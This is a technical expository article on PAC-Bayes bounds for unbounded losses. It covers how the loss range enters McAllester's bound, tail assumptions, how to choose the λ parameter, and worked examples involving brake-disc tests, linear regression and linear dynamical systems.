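# PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses

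## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and where the loss range enters

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit, computed from a finite sample, on the expected loss of a randomised predictor. The bound holds with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to Leslie Valiant's theory of learning. "Bayes" refers to a pair of distributions over predictors that resemble the prior and posterior of Bayesian statistics. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a forerunner in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first bounds in the modern form soon afterwards. Researchers have since used such bounds to certify classifiers and to design learning algorithms that minimise the bound.

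Most of these theorems require every loss to lie in a fixed interval, usually 0 to 1. The error count for classifying photographs meets this condition, but squared forecasting errors and compensation payments either have no such interval or need one so wide that the bound becomes useless. Seeing where the proof uses the condition makes the ways around it easier to follow.

### Risk, prior and posterior

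A hypothesis h is a single candidate predictor or decision rule. The loss ℓ(h, z) measures how bad the output of h is on one example z. The sample consists of n examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The risk L(h) is the expected loss on a new example from that distribution, and the empirical risk L̂(h) is the average loss over the sample. We can compute L̂(h) from the sample, but not L(h), because the distribution is unknown.

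Suppose a manufacturer of brake discs has four automatic tests, A to D, each of which passes or rejects a disc. It tries them on 1,000 discs whose true condition its engineers know. The loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Test A is wrong on 10% of the sample, test B on 12%, and tests C and D much more often. These percentages are the tests' empirical risks. A test's risk is its error rate on future discs.

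PAC-Bayes theory deals with a probability distribution Q over the tests. For each new disc, the manufacturer draws a test at random from Q and follows its verdict. Write L(Q) and L̂(Q) for the averages of L(h) and L̂(h) under Q. For example, a weight of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B gives L̂(Q) = 0.106. The manufacturer may choose Q, called the posterior, after looking at the data, but must fix another distribution, the prior P, before seeing the data. Here P puts a weight of 1/4 on each test. The names are slightly misleading because, as Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, the prior is a tool for the analysis that the learning algorithm can ignore, and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule.

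When the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, we can avoid the random draw by averaging the hypotheses' predictions under Q. The averaged predictor has a risk no larger than L(Q), so the same bound covers it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

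For the brake tests this is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25), or about 0.78. Putting all of Q's weight on A would raise it to ln 4, about 1.39, and leaving Q equal to P would make it zero. It is infinite if Q puts weight on any hypothesis that has zero probability under P. With infinitely many hypotheses, a ratio of densities replaces the ratio of probabilities.

### McAllester's bound and its scaling with the range

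For losses between 0 and 1, McAllester's bound is the following. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for every posterior Q at once,

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Versions of the bound differ in their constants. The 2√n here, valid for n ≥ 8, comes from Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004). With 1,000 discs and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.063, so the manufacturer can bound the error rate of the randomised test by 0.169. The inequality holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so the manufacturer can also choose the Q that minimises the right-hand side without losing the guarantee.

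The added term shrinks as the sample grows, and it increases with the KL divergence and the required confidence. Cutting δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises the term only from 0.063 to 0.079, because δ enters through a logarithm. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) calls a bound "high-probability" only if its dependence on δ is logarithmic, and notes that many extensions to unbounded losses don't meet this criterion.

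Now let the loss lie between a and b. The rescaled loss (ℓ − a)/(b − a) lies between 0 and 1, so McAllester's bound applies to it, and multiplying through by b − a gives

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) treats this rescaling as routine, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) states the theorem directly for a general interval. Rescaling changes neither the KL divergence nor the sample size, so the added term is proportional to b − a, even if losses rarely come near b.

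Suppose the manufacturer counts losses in euros, and a wrong verdict can cost up to 10,000. The added term is then 629 euros per disc, even if no error in the sample cost more than 50. If the maximum is 10 million, the added term is 629,000 euros. The sample needed to bring the term below a fixed amount grows roughly as the square of the range. If inspecting a disc by hand costs 40 euros, bringing the added term alone below that, with the same KL divergence, would take about 340,000 discs for the lower maximum and about 560 billion for the higher one.

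Sharper bounds for bounded losses reduce this growth but don't eliminate it. The Seeger–Langford bound limits the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with success probability L̂(Q) and the other with L(Q), rather than the difference L(Q) − L̂(Q). If a = 0 and every loss in the sample is zero, it puts L(Q) at no more than about b(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. The two sample sizes then fall sharply, to about 2,100 and 3 million discs, but the bound is still proportional to the range b.

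### The proof in three steps

The usual proof combines a change of measure, Markov's inequality and Hoeffding's lemma. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the full proof for a version of the bound with a free parameter λ > 0. The user must fix λ before seeing the data, and how to choose it is a separate problem.

The first obstacle is that Q depends on the sample, so the ordinary laws of averages for a fixed hypothesis do not apply to it. An inequality due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan replaces the average under Q by an average under the fixed prior. For any function φ of the hypothesis whose exponential average is finite,

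$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\varphi(h)}\right]$$

To prove the inequality, let P′ be the prior reweighted by e^φ and normalised. By definition, KL(Q‖P′) = KL(Q‖P) − E[φ] + ln E[e^φ], where the first expectation is under Q and the second under P. The inequality follows because a KL divergence is never negative. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) describes this change of measure as a key step of most PAC-Bayesian proofs. With φ(h) = λn(L(h) − L̂(h)), the inequality holds for every sample and every Q. The derivation so far does not involve probability over samples or the size of the loss.

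The right-hand side now contains the quantity

$$X=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\lambda n(L(h)-\hat L(h))}\right]$$

which varies with the sample but does not involve Q. Markov's inequality limits how large X can be. A non-negative random variable exceeds 1/δ times its own expectation with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, ln X is at most ln E[X] + ln(1/δ). One application serves all posteriors, since Q has dropped out. Markov's inequality requires only that X be non-negative, which an exponential always is. Dividing by λn gives

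$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{1}{\lambda n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\mathbb{E}[X]\right]$$

This is already a PAC-Bayes bound, and it is valid for unbounded losses. But we cannot compute it, because E[X], the exponential moment averaged over the prior, depends on the unknown data distribution.

The last step replaces E[X] by a known number. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the two expectations inside E[X] can change places, and it is enough to deal with one fixed hypothesis at a time. The examples are independent, so the exponential moment for the whole sample is a product of n factors, one per example. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor. If a random variable U lies between a and b, then for every t

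$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(U-\mathbb{E}U)}\right]\;\le\;e^{t^2(b-a)^2/8}$$

The 8 has a simple origin. A variable that lies between a and b has variance at most (b − a)²/4, and the right-hand side is exactly the exponential moment of a Gaussian with that variance. Multiplying the n factors together and substituting gives

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{\lambda(b-a)^2}{8}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}$$

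and here the range appears for the first time.

If the user could choose λ after seeing the data, the last two terms would add up to (b − a)√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), which is McAllester's bound without the 2√n. But λ must be fixed in advance, and the best λ depends on Q, which depends on the data. McAllester's bound avoids λ by applying the same three steps to a different function, n times the two-coin KL divergence between L̂(h) and L(h). Maurer showed that the exponential moment of this function is at most 2√n for losses between 0 and 1. The square root then comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the two-coin divergence below by twice the squared difference between its arguments. The range matters just as much here, because a coin's success probability cannot exceed 1.

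Rivasplata and colleagues carry out the change of measure and the Markov step for an arbitrary function of sample and hypothesis, requiring only that its exponential moment be finite. They observe that the three usual assumptions, a prior fixed without data, a bounded loss and independent examples, served only to control that moment. The argument can therefore be adapted to unbounded losses in only a few places. Some methods replace Hoeffding's lemma with tail assumptions, a separate range for each hypothesis, or second-moment arguments. Others keep the lemma and cap the loss. Methods based on other divergences replace the change of measure and no longer need an exponential moment. Supermartingale arguments replace Markov's inequality with Ville's, which extends it to whole sequences.

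The exponential moment can be finite even when the loss is unbounded. For a loss that is never negative, L(h) − L̂(h) cannot exceed L(h), so the moment for a fixed h is at most exp(λnL(h)), which is finite whenever the risk is. But this upper bound depends on the risk, which is the quantity we want to bound. Substituting it into the PAC-Bayes bound makes the right-hand side at least as large as the prior's average risk, which is also unknown. When the loss is unbounded, every method therefore needs some outside knowledge to bound the moment by a known number.

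### Losses without a ceiling

Many common losses are unbounded. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) lists squared and absolute error in regression and cross-entropy in classification among the standard examples. Squared error is bounded if both predictions and outcomes are bounded, which is reasonable to assume for exam marks but not for insurance claims.

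Cross-entropy, or log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. If a language model gave the next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one in a billion, its loss on that token is about 30 bits, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) and *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) both cap the loss by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the uniform part has weight α, no token has a probability below α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log(V/α). With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01, the cap is about 22 bits. This method works because engineers are free to alter the model's probabilities, and it cannot cap a loss such as the harm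 from a brake failure.

Monetary cost and physical harm are difficult cases for that reason. A safety claim of the form "the expected harm from this system is below x" is a claim about risk, with harm as the loss. Hoeffding's lemma gives no bound if nobody can name a maximum harm. If somebody names a maximum high enough to be beyond dispute, the added term grows in proportion to it. A lower maximum gives a tighter bound, but the theorem doesn't apply if a larger loss is possible.

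If the loss were instead 1 for any accident and 0 otherwise, McAllester's bound would apply directly and limit how often accidents happen. Bounding the expected harm would still require knowing how severe accidents are on average, and severity has no upper limit.

### What "non-vacuous" means

A bound is vacuous when it gives no information beyond what we knew without the data. For a bounded loss, this usually means that the bound is at least as large as the maximum loss. Alquier considers choosing among 100 classifiers on 1,000 examples, where a best empirical error of 0.26 gives an informative bound of 0.322 with 95% confidence. He also considers a small neural network for images of 10,000 pixels, with 100 hidden units. Each weight is either +1 or −1, so there are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. With 10,000 training images and no training errors, the bound on the error rate is about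 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58, but the formula gives the lower figure), which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

With a million images the same formula gives 0.59, which is non-vacuous by the maximum-loss test. But a coin toss has an error rate of 0.5 on any two-way classification problem without using any data, so a bound of 0.59 does not show that the classifier is better than a coin toss. Even for bounded losses, then, whether a bound is vacuous depends on what it is compared with.

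In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for practical neural networks, which did much to make the field popular. The best such bounds are still considerably weaker than estimates from a held-out test set, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). For language models, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes vacuous results partly to the number of parameters and partly to the unbounded log-loss. A held-out test set solves only the first problem. The predictor is fixed before the test data arrive, so the KL term disappears, but Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed predictor contains the same factor b − a.

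With an unbounded loss the maximum is infinite, so every finite bound would pass the usual test. A useful comparison needs another value that is known without data and matters to the decision. The natural candidate is the cost of a safe fallback action. The brake manufacturer can always inspect by hand for 40 euros a disc. A bound of 25 euros on the expected cost of the automatic test would justify switching to it. A bound of 629 euros would not, although it is finite and correct and the true expected cost may be 3 euros. Failing the comparison shows only that the sample and the assumptions are not enough to establish that the automatic test is cheap enough, not that the test is dangerous.

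Sometimes no fallback has a known loss. A regulator who withholds a drug leaves a disease untreated, and the loss from withholding it may be as uncertain as the loss from approving it. The comparison then requires an upper bound on one loss and a lower bound on the other.

The failure probability δ also matters more when the loss is unbounded. If the loss lies between 0 and b, and the computed bound never exceeds B, then the risk averaged over all possible samples is at most B + δb, because the risk cannot exceed b even when the bound fails. Without an upper limit b, this guarantee no longer follows, and the risk can be arbitrarily large on the samples where the bound fails, which make up to 5% of the total when δ = 0.05.

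## Assuming how fast the tails fall: sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma losses

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the exponential moment of any loss with a bounded range. Some unbounded losses satisfy a bound of the same form. For example, a Gaussian variable has no maximum, but its exponential moment is finite for every λ. The most direct way to drop the range condition is therefore to assume the bound on the exponential moment. The user then has to specify, instead of a maximum loss, one or two numbers that describe how quickly large deviations become improbable.

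### The general theorem

Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, left this assumption open. Their theorem is the bound that the standard proof reaches after its Markov step, here with Ψ for the term ln E[X]:

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{1}{\lambda n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\Psi(\lambda,n)\right],\qquad \Psi(\lambda,n)=\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda n(L(h)-\hat L(h))}\right]$$

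The inner expectation is over samples. The bound can be computed if a known function upper-bounds Ψ on some interval of λ. Alquier and colleagues call this condition a Hoeffding assumption, because Hoeffding's lemma gives such a function when losses are bounded. They add that averaging over the prior allows some unbounded losses, since a hypothesis with a very large exponential moment adds little to the average if the prior gives it little enough weight.

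Ψ depends on neither the posterior nor the sample, so it doesn't affect which posterior Q minimises the right-hand side for a given λ. That minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, whose probabilities are proportional to P(h)exp(−λnL̂(h)). Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019) observe in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* that a learner can compute this posterior without knowing Ψ. The learner therefore needs a tail assumption only to certify the result, because the value of the bound depends on Ψ.

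### One function above every CGF

For independent examples and a fixed hypothesis, the logarithm of the whole sample's exponential moment is nΛ_h(λ), where

$$\Lambda_h(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(L(h)-\ell(h,z))}\right]$$

This is the cumulant generating function (CGF) of the negative loss. The sign matters. An upper bound on risk fails when the sample looks better than it should, so the relevant deviations are those of the loss below its mean. (When the loss is never negative, this lower tail is much easier to control than the upper one, which is the starting point of the second-moment bounds.)

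Suppose a known convex function ψ, with ψ(0) = ψ′(0) = 0, lies above Λ_h for every hypothesis h and every λ between 0 and some limit. Then Ψ is at most nψ(λ), and the theorem becomes

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac{\psi(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, prove the bound in this generality. Two choices of ψ cover most applications:

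- For a sub-Gaussian loss, ψ(λ) = λ²σ²/2, so the last term is λσ²/2. A loss between a and b qualifies with σ = (b − a)/2, which gives back the term λ(b − a)²/8 from Hoeffding's lemma.
- For a sub-gamma loss, ψ(λ) = λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for λ below 1/c, so the last term is λσ²/(2(1 − cλ)). Setting c = 0 recovers the sub-Gaussian case.

The parameter σ² acts as a variance, and the scale c allows for tails that fall only exponentially. For example, if L(h) − ℓ(h, z) is distributed as an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted to have mean zero, its CGF is −λ − ln(1 − λ). This is infinite for λ ≥ 1, so no sub-Gaussian ψ bounds it from above, but the sub-gamma ψ with σ = c = 1 does. Such tails can arise when a loss has no lower bound, as with the log-loss of a model that predicts probability densities.

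The condition has to hold for each hypothesis separately. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* introduced the sub-gamma version, but it states the condition for the exponential moment of one example averaged over the prior, which is too weak. All n examples share one hypothesis, so the proof has to bound the prior average of the n-th power of the single-example moment. That average is at least as large as the n-th power of the prior average of the moment, and can be far larger.

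Banerjee and Montúfar's derivation, which builds on a 2006 inequality of Tong Zhang, isolates what the assumption contributes. With no tail condition at all, the same argument gives an upper bound of L̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn) on the posterior average of

$$M_\lambda(h)=-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda\ell(h,z)}\right]$$

M_λ(h) never exceeds the risk L(h), and it discounts large losses heavily. For example, if the loss is 10 million euros with probability one in a million and zero otherwise, the risk is 10 euros, but with λ = 0.001 per euro, M_λ(h) is a tenth of a cent. The gap between L(h) and M_λ(h) is Λ_h(λ)/λ, so the term ψ(λ)/λ has to cover nearly the whole 10 euros. Almost all of the bound's information about a rare and costly outcome therefore comes from ψ, which the user supplied.

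### The inverse conjugate

A larger λ shrinks the KL term and raises ψ(λ)/λ. Write y for (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n. The smallest value that the two terms can reach together is

$$\psi_*^{-1}(y)=\inf_{\lambda}\frac{y+\psi(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

The convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*(t), is the largest value of λt − ψ(λ) over the permitted λ. By the Cramér–Chernoff bound, for a single hypothesis h fixed in advance, the probability that L(h) exceeds L̂(h) by t or more is at most exp(−nψ*(t)). The inverse of ψ* therefore converts an exponent back into a deviation.

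In the sub-Gaussian case the task is to minimise y/λ + λσ²/2. The two terms are equal at λ = √(2y)/σ, where the sum is

$$\psi_*^{-1}(y)=\sqrt{2\sigma^2y}$$

In the sub-gamma case the best choice is λ = √(2y)/(σ + c√(2y)), which is always below 1/c. The KL term is then σ√(y/2) + cy and the tail term is σ√(y/2), so

$$\psi_*^{-1}(y)=\sqrt{2\sigma^2y}+cy$$

If the KL divergence stays fixed as the sample grows, y and the extra term cy both fall as 1/n, faster than the square-root term. The heavier tail therefore matters mainly in small samples or when the posterior is far from the prior.

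For the brake manufacturer, with 1,000 discs, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 0.78, y is about 0.0038. Suppose its engineers can justify σ = 100 euros for the cost of a wrong verdict. With the ideal λ, the added term is then 8.7 euros per disc, and a scale c of 1,000 euros would add another 3.8. If the engineers know only that the cost lies between 0 and 10,000 euros, σ is 5,000 euros and the added term is 434 euros. Only the tail assumption with σ = 100 gives a bound that could justify replacing a 40-euro inspection.

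### What a fixed λ costs

These figures assume the ideal λ. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* instead sets λ = 1, for a reason unrelated to tightness. When the loss is log-loss, exp(−nL̂(h)) is the likelihood of the sample, so the Gibbs posterior with λ = 1 is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Minimising the bound then amounts to maximising the marginal likelihood, the quantity that Bayesians use to compare models. For a sub-gamma loss with c below 1 the bound is

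$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2(1-c)}$$

The last term does not depend on the sample size n. With λ = 1, the upper bound on the exponential moment of the whole sample is exp(nψ(1)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λn = n leaves the constant ψ(1). The PAC-Bayes bound therefore exceeds the empirical risk by at least ψ(1), however large the sample.

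Letting λ shrink as 1/√n repairs the defect. With λ = 1/√n, and n larger than c², the two terms become

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2(\sqrt n-c)}$$

Both terms now go to zero if the KL divergence stays fixed, though the KL term shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. The table gives their sum for σ² = 0.28 and c = 0.005, both from an experiment in the same paper, with KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) set to 20 for illustration.

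| Sample size | λ = 1 | λ = 1/√n | Ideal λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.341 | 2.014 | 0.336 |
| 10,000 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

The ideal λ is √(2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)))/(σ√n), which here is about 12/√n. With 100 examples, λ = 1 is therefore close to ideal. With a million, λ = 1 makes the sum more than 40 times as large as the ideal λ would, and λ = 1/√n makes it about six times as large.

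The multiplier λ contains σ because λ is measured per unit of loss, here per euro. Setting λ = 1/√n makes the guarantee depend on the unit of currency. For the brake costs with σ = 100 euros, the added term is 158 euros when the manufacturer counts in euros and about 15,800 euros when it counts in cents. With λ = 1/(σ√n), the term is 13.5 euros in either unit.

### Choosing λ after seeing the data

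To reach 8.7 euros, the manufacturer would have to choose λ using the KL divergence, which depends on the sample. The theorem covers one λ at a time, and each λ has its own set of samples, with total probability up to δ, on which its bound fails. If δ = 0.05, twenty values of λ could fail on twenty disjoint sets that together cover every possible sample, so somebody who picked λ after looking at the data could be wrong every time.

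Some papers have ignored this and substituted the ideal λ, which gives a tidy formula. Banerjee and Montúfar pointed out that Fredrik Hellström and Giuseppe Durisi had done so in two 2020 papers, optimising the parameter "for free". Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues found the same mistake in a 2021 paper by Benjamin Guedj and Louis Pujol. Hellström and Durisi corrected theirs in 2021, with an argument that works only for sub-Gaussian variables. The mistake doesn't change the rate of the bounds, but it omits a logarithmic term, which matters when someone needs a reliable numerical value.

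Bounds on the average over all samples don't have this problem. Banerjee and Montúfar show that the expected gap between risk and empirical risk is at most ψ*⁻¹(E[KL]/n), where E[KL] is the expected KL divergence. Since E[KL] is a fixed number, λ can depend on it. But such a bound doesn't give a confidence level for the one sample the manufacturer has.

The traditional way to choose λ after seeing the data is to use a grid. The user fixes m values of λ in advance and applies the theorem to each with failure probability δ/m. By the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, all m bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The user can then pick the best bound after seeing the data, but ln(1/δ) becomes ln(m/δ). In the sub-Gaussian case, a λ that is off by a factor r multiplies the added term by (r + 1/r)/2.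 If each value on the grid is twice the last, rounding λ to the grid makes r at most √2 and increases the added term by at most 6%. With ten such values, the brake manufacturer's bound would be at most 11.7 euros, provided the best λ lies within the span of the grid.

John Langford and Rich Caruana, and separately Olivier Catoni, used grids in which each value is e times the previous one, so only about 1 + ln n values cover the range from 1/n to 1. Banerjee and Montúfar give a bound for sub-Gaussian losses that holds for all λ up to a chosen maximum. It multiplies the KL term by a constant slightly above 1 and adds a term that grows only as ln ln n.

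Grids have two weaknesses, according to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues. The best λ depends on δ and on the shape of ψ as well as on the data, so it may lie outside the grid. And turning the result into a formula without λ requires an explicit expression for the best λ, which some functions ψ don't have. Their alternative is to divide up the possible outcomes instead of the values of λ:

1. Sort the possible outcomes by the size of the KL divergence: up to 1, between 1 and 2, and so on up to n.
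2. In slice k, replace the KL divergence by its upper limit k. The best λ for (k + ln(1/δ))/(λn) + ψ(λ)/λ is now a number λ_k that anyone can work out before seeing data.
3. Apply the theorem to each of λ_1, …, λ_n with failure probability δ/n.
4. Look at the data, find the slice that contains the actual KL divergence and use its λ_k. Since k is less than KL(Q‖P) + 1, rounding up costs at most 1.

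The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior with a KL divergence of at most n satisfies

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\psi_*^{-1}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{en}{\delta}}{n}\right)$$

The factor n inside the logarithm accounts for the n slices, and the factor e accounts for the rounding. For the brake tests, the added term is 15.3 euros, compared with the unattainable 8.7 euros. The theorem gives no bound when the KL divergence is larger than n. The three consider this case uninteresting because the added term would not shrink with more data anyway.

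Somebody with an unbounded loss may still want a finite number in that region, and a second theorem in the same paper provides one. It uses infinitely many slices and gives slice k a failure probability of 6δ/(π²k²), a series that adds up to δ. The cut-off disappears, and so does ln n:

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\psi_*^{-1}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{e\pi^2(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+1)^2}{6\delta}}{n}\right)$$

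The penalty now depends on the KL divergence. It is smaller than the penalty for n slices when the divergence is small compared with √n, and larger when the divergence is well above √n. The brake manufacturer's added term falls to 11.3 euros. A simpler corollary has 1.1 KL(Q‖P) + ln(10eπ²/δ) in the numerator and gives an added term of 13.7 euros.

Because ψ*⁻¹ is a minimum over λ, either theorem implies that the corresponding fixed-λ bound holds for all λ simultaneously, so a learner can tune λ on the data. This is particularly useful for the Gibbs posterior because, as Alquier points out, changing λ changes the predictor as well as the bound.

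### Squared error with Gaussian residuals

In linear regression with Gaussian noise, everything in these bounds can be written down exactly. Suppose the residual of hypothesis h, the difference between the outcome and its prediction, is Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. The squared error then has mean v, so v is the risk. The expectation of exp(−λ × residual²) is (1 + 2λv) to the power −1/2, and therefore

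$$\Lambda_h(\lambda)=\lambda v-\tfrac12\ln(1+2\lambda v)\;\le\;\lambda^2v^2$$

The inequality follows from ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x²/2 for positive x. Comparing λ²v² with λ²σ²/2 shows that the loss is sub-Gaussian in the direction that matters, with σ² = 2v². This value is the variance of the squared residual, so no smaller σ would work. The loss is not sub-Gaussian in the other direction, because the expectation of exp(λ × residual²) is infinite once λ reaches 1/(2v).

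Shalaeva and colleagues derive the exact moment for linear predictors with weights w, and a simplified upper limit that is twice as large as λ²v². They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with variance σ_x² in each coordinate, and that the outcome equals a linear function with unknown true weights w* plus noise of variance σ_e². The residual variance is then

$$v_w=\sigma_x^2\|w-w^*\|^2+\sigma_e^2$$

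which grows without limit as w moves away from w*. Every hypothesis has its own σ, equal to √2 times v_w, and no single σ serves them all.

One solution is to restrict the weights to a ball. For example, with σ_x = 1, noise variance 1/9, true weights of length 1/2 and a ball of radius 1, the worst hypothesis in the ball has v = 2.36, so the common σ must be at least 3.34. For the true weights alone, which are the best hypothesis, 0.157 would be enough. The added term is therefore 21 times larger than that hypothesis requires, because of hypotheses that the posterior may never use. Finding the worst v also requires knowing the noise, the inputs and the length of w*. The bounds with hypothesis-dependent ranges instead give each hypothesis its own tail function.

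The other option, suggested by Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, is to choose a prior that gives little weight to parameters with large exponential moments. A Gaussian prior with variance σ_π² on each weight is not light-tailed enough. Apart from slower-growing factors, the exponential moment of the sample grows as exp(λnσ_x²‖w‖²), while the prior density falls as exp(−‖w‖²/(2σ_π²)). The integral of their product is finite only if λn stays below about 1/(2σ_x²σ_π²). With σ_x = 1 and σ_π² = 1/100, this upper limit is 50. For δ = 0.05, the term (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn) is then at least 0.06, however large the sample and even if the posterior equals the prior. Shalaeva and colleagues state that their bound converges to the true risk when λn grows with n at a suitable rate. This is wrong for a Gaussian prior, because the moment term becomes infinite once λn exceeds the upper limit.

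The same ceiling undermines the experiment behind σ² = 0.28 and c = 0.005. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* fitted a Bayesian linear regression with 20 inputs to synthetic data, using training samples of 10 to a million points. Its sub-gamma bound was lower than two bounds for bounded losses, which the paper applied to the loss cropped to between 1 and 4. The paper acknowledges a permanent gap of σ²/(2(1 − c)), about 0.14. But λ = 1 means λn = n, and with this prior and this loss the averaged moment is infinite for samples larger than 200, so the theorem does not support the plotted bound beyond that size.

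A smaller λ would not close the gap here either. The derivation of σ² and c drops the factor exp(−λℓ), which is at most 1, and keeps only exp(λL(h)). The resulting σ² has a factor of 1/λ, so ψ(λ)/λ never falls below the prior's average squared-error risk, rescaled to the log-loss. In the experiment that average is 0.14, almost exactly the reported gap. Shalaeva and colleagues likewise conclude that the earlier regression bound does not converge for any choice of λ.

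### A current use: linear dynamical systems

Engineers often model a machine or a process as a linear dynamical system. Each hidden state is a linear function of the previous state, the input and noise, and sensors record a linear function of the state. The learner sees one long record of inputs and outputs and must predict the next output. The examples are not independent because each depends on the past. Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems*, prove a PAC-Bayes bound for this setting with sub-Gaussian noise. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for such systems required bounded noise, did not converge to the true risk, or depended on 1/δ rather than log(1/δ).

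For a record of n time steps, the gap between risk and empirical risk is of order (ln n)^r/√n. The exponent r is 0 if the noise is bounded. For unbounded noise, r is 1 if the loss is Lipschitz (it changes at most in proportion to changes in the prediction error) and 3/2 for squared error. At 10,000 time steps, the three rates are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.28, ignoring constants.

The sample no longer splits into n independent factors, so inserting a sub-Gaussian ψ is not enough for the proof. Petreczky and colleagues cut the noise off at a level proportional to ln n, apply a concentration inequality for weakly dependent bounded sequences, and separately control the error from the cut-off. For squared error, they first show that, with high probability, every prediction error in the record stays below a limit that grows slowly with n. On such records, squared error coincides with a capped, Lipschitz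 loss. They avoid the λ problem by fixing λ in advance, at a value proportional to 1/(√n(ln n)^r).

The bound's constants depend on the unknown system that generated the data, in particular on how strongly and for how long it responds to a shock, and on the sub-Gaussian norm, which measures the spread of the noise. For unbounded noise, one constant contains the exponential of 196 times the square of this norm. If the norm is 1, the constant exceeds 10⁸⁶, and no conceivable record would be long enough to make the bound informative. If the norm is 0.1, the same constant can be as small as about ten. Measuring the outputs in larger units lowers the norm, but converting the bound back to the original units multiplies the rest of it accordingly. The theorem establishes how fast the gap closes, but an informative numerical guarantee would require small noise and a well-understood system.

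### Where σ and c come from

In the published examples, σ and c come from the design of the problem. For a bounded loss, σ is half the range. In the synthetic regressions, the researchers generated the data and could calculate the tail from the noise and the true weights. In the linear-systems bound, the constants are properties of the data-generating system, which the learner does not know. Elsewhere, an engineer or statistician has to supply σ and c from a physical model, experience with similar products, or a conventional choice of distribution.

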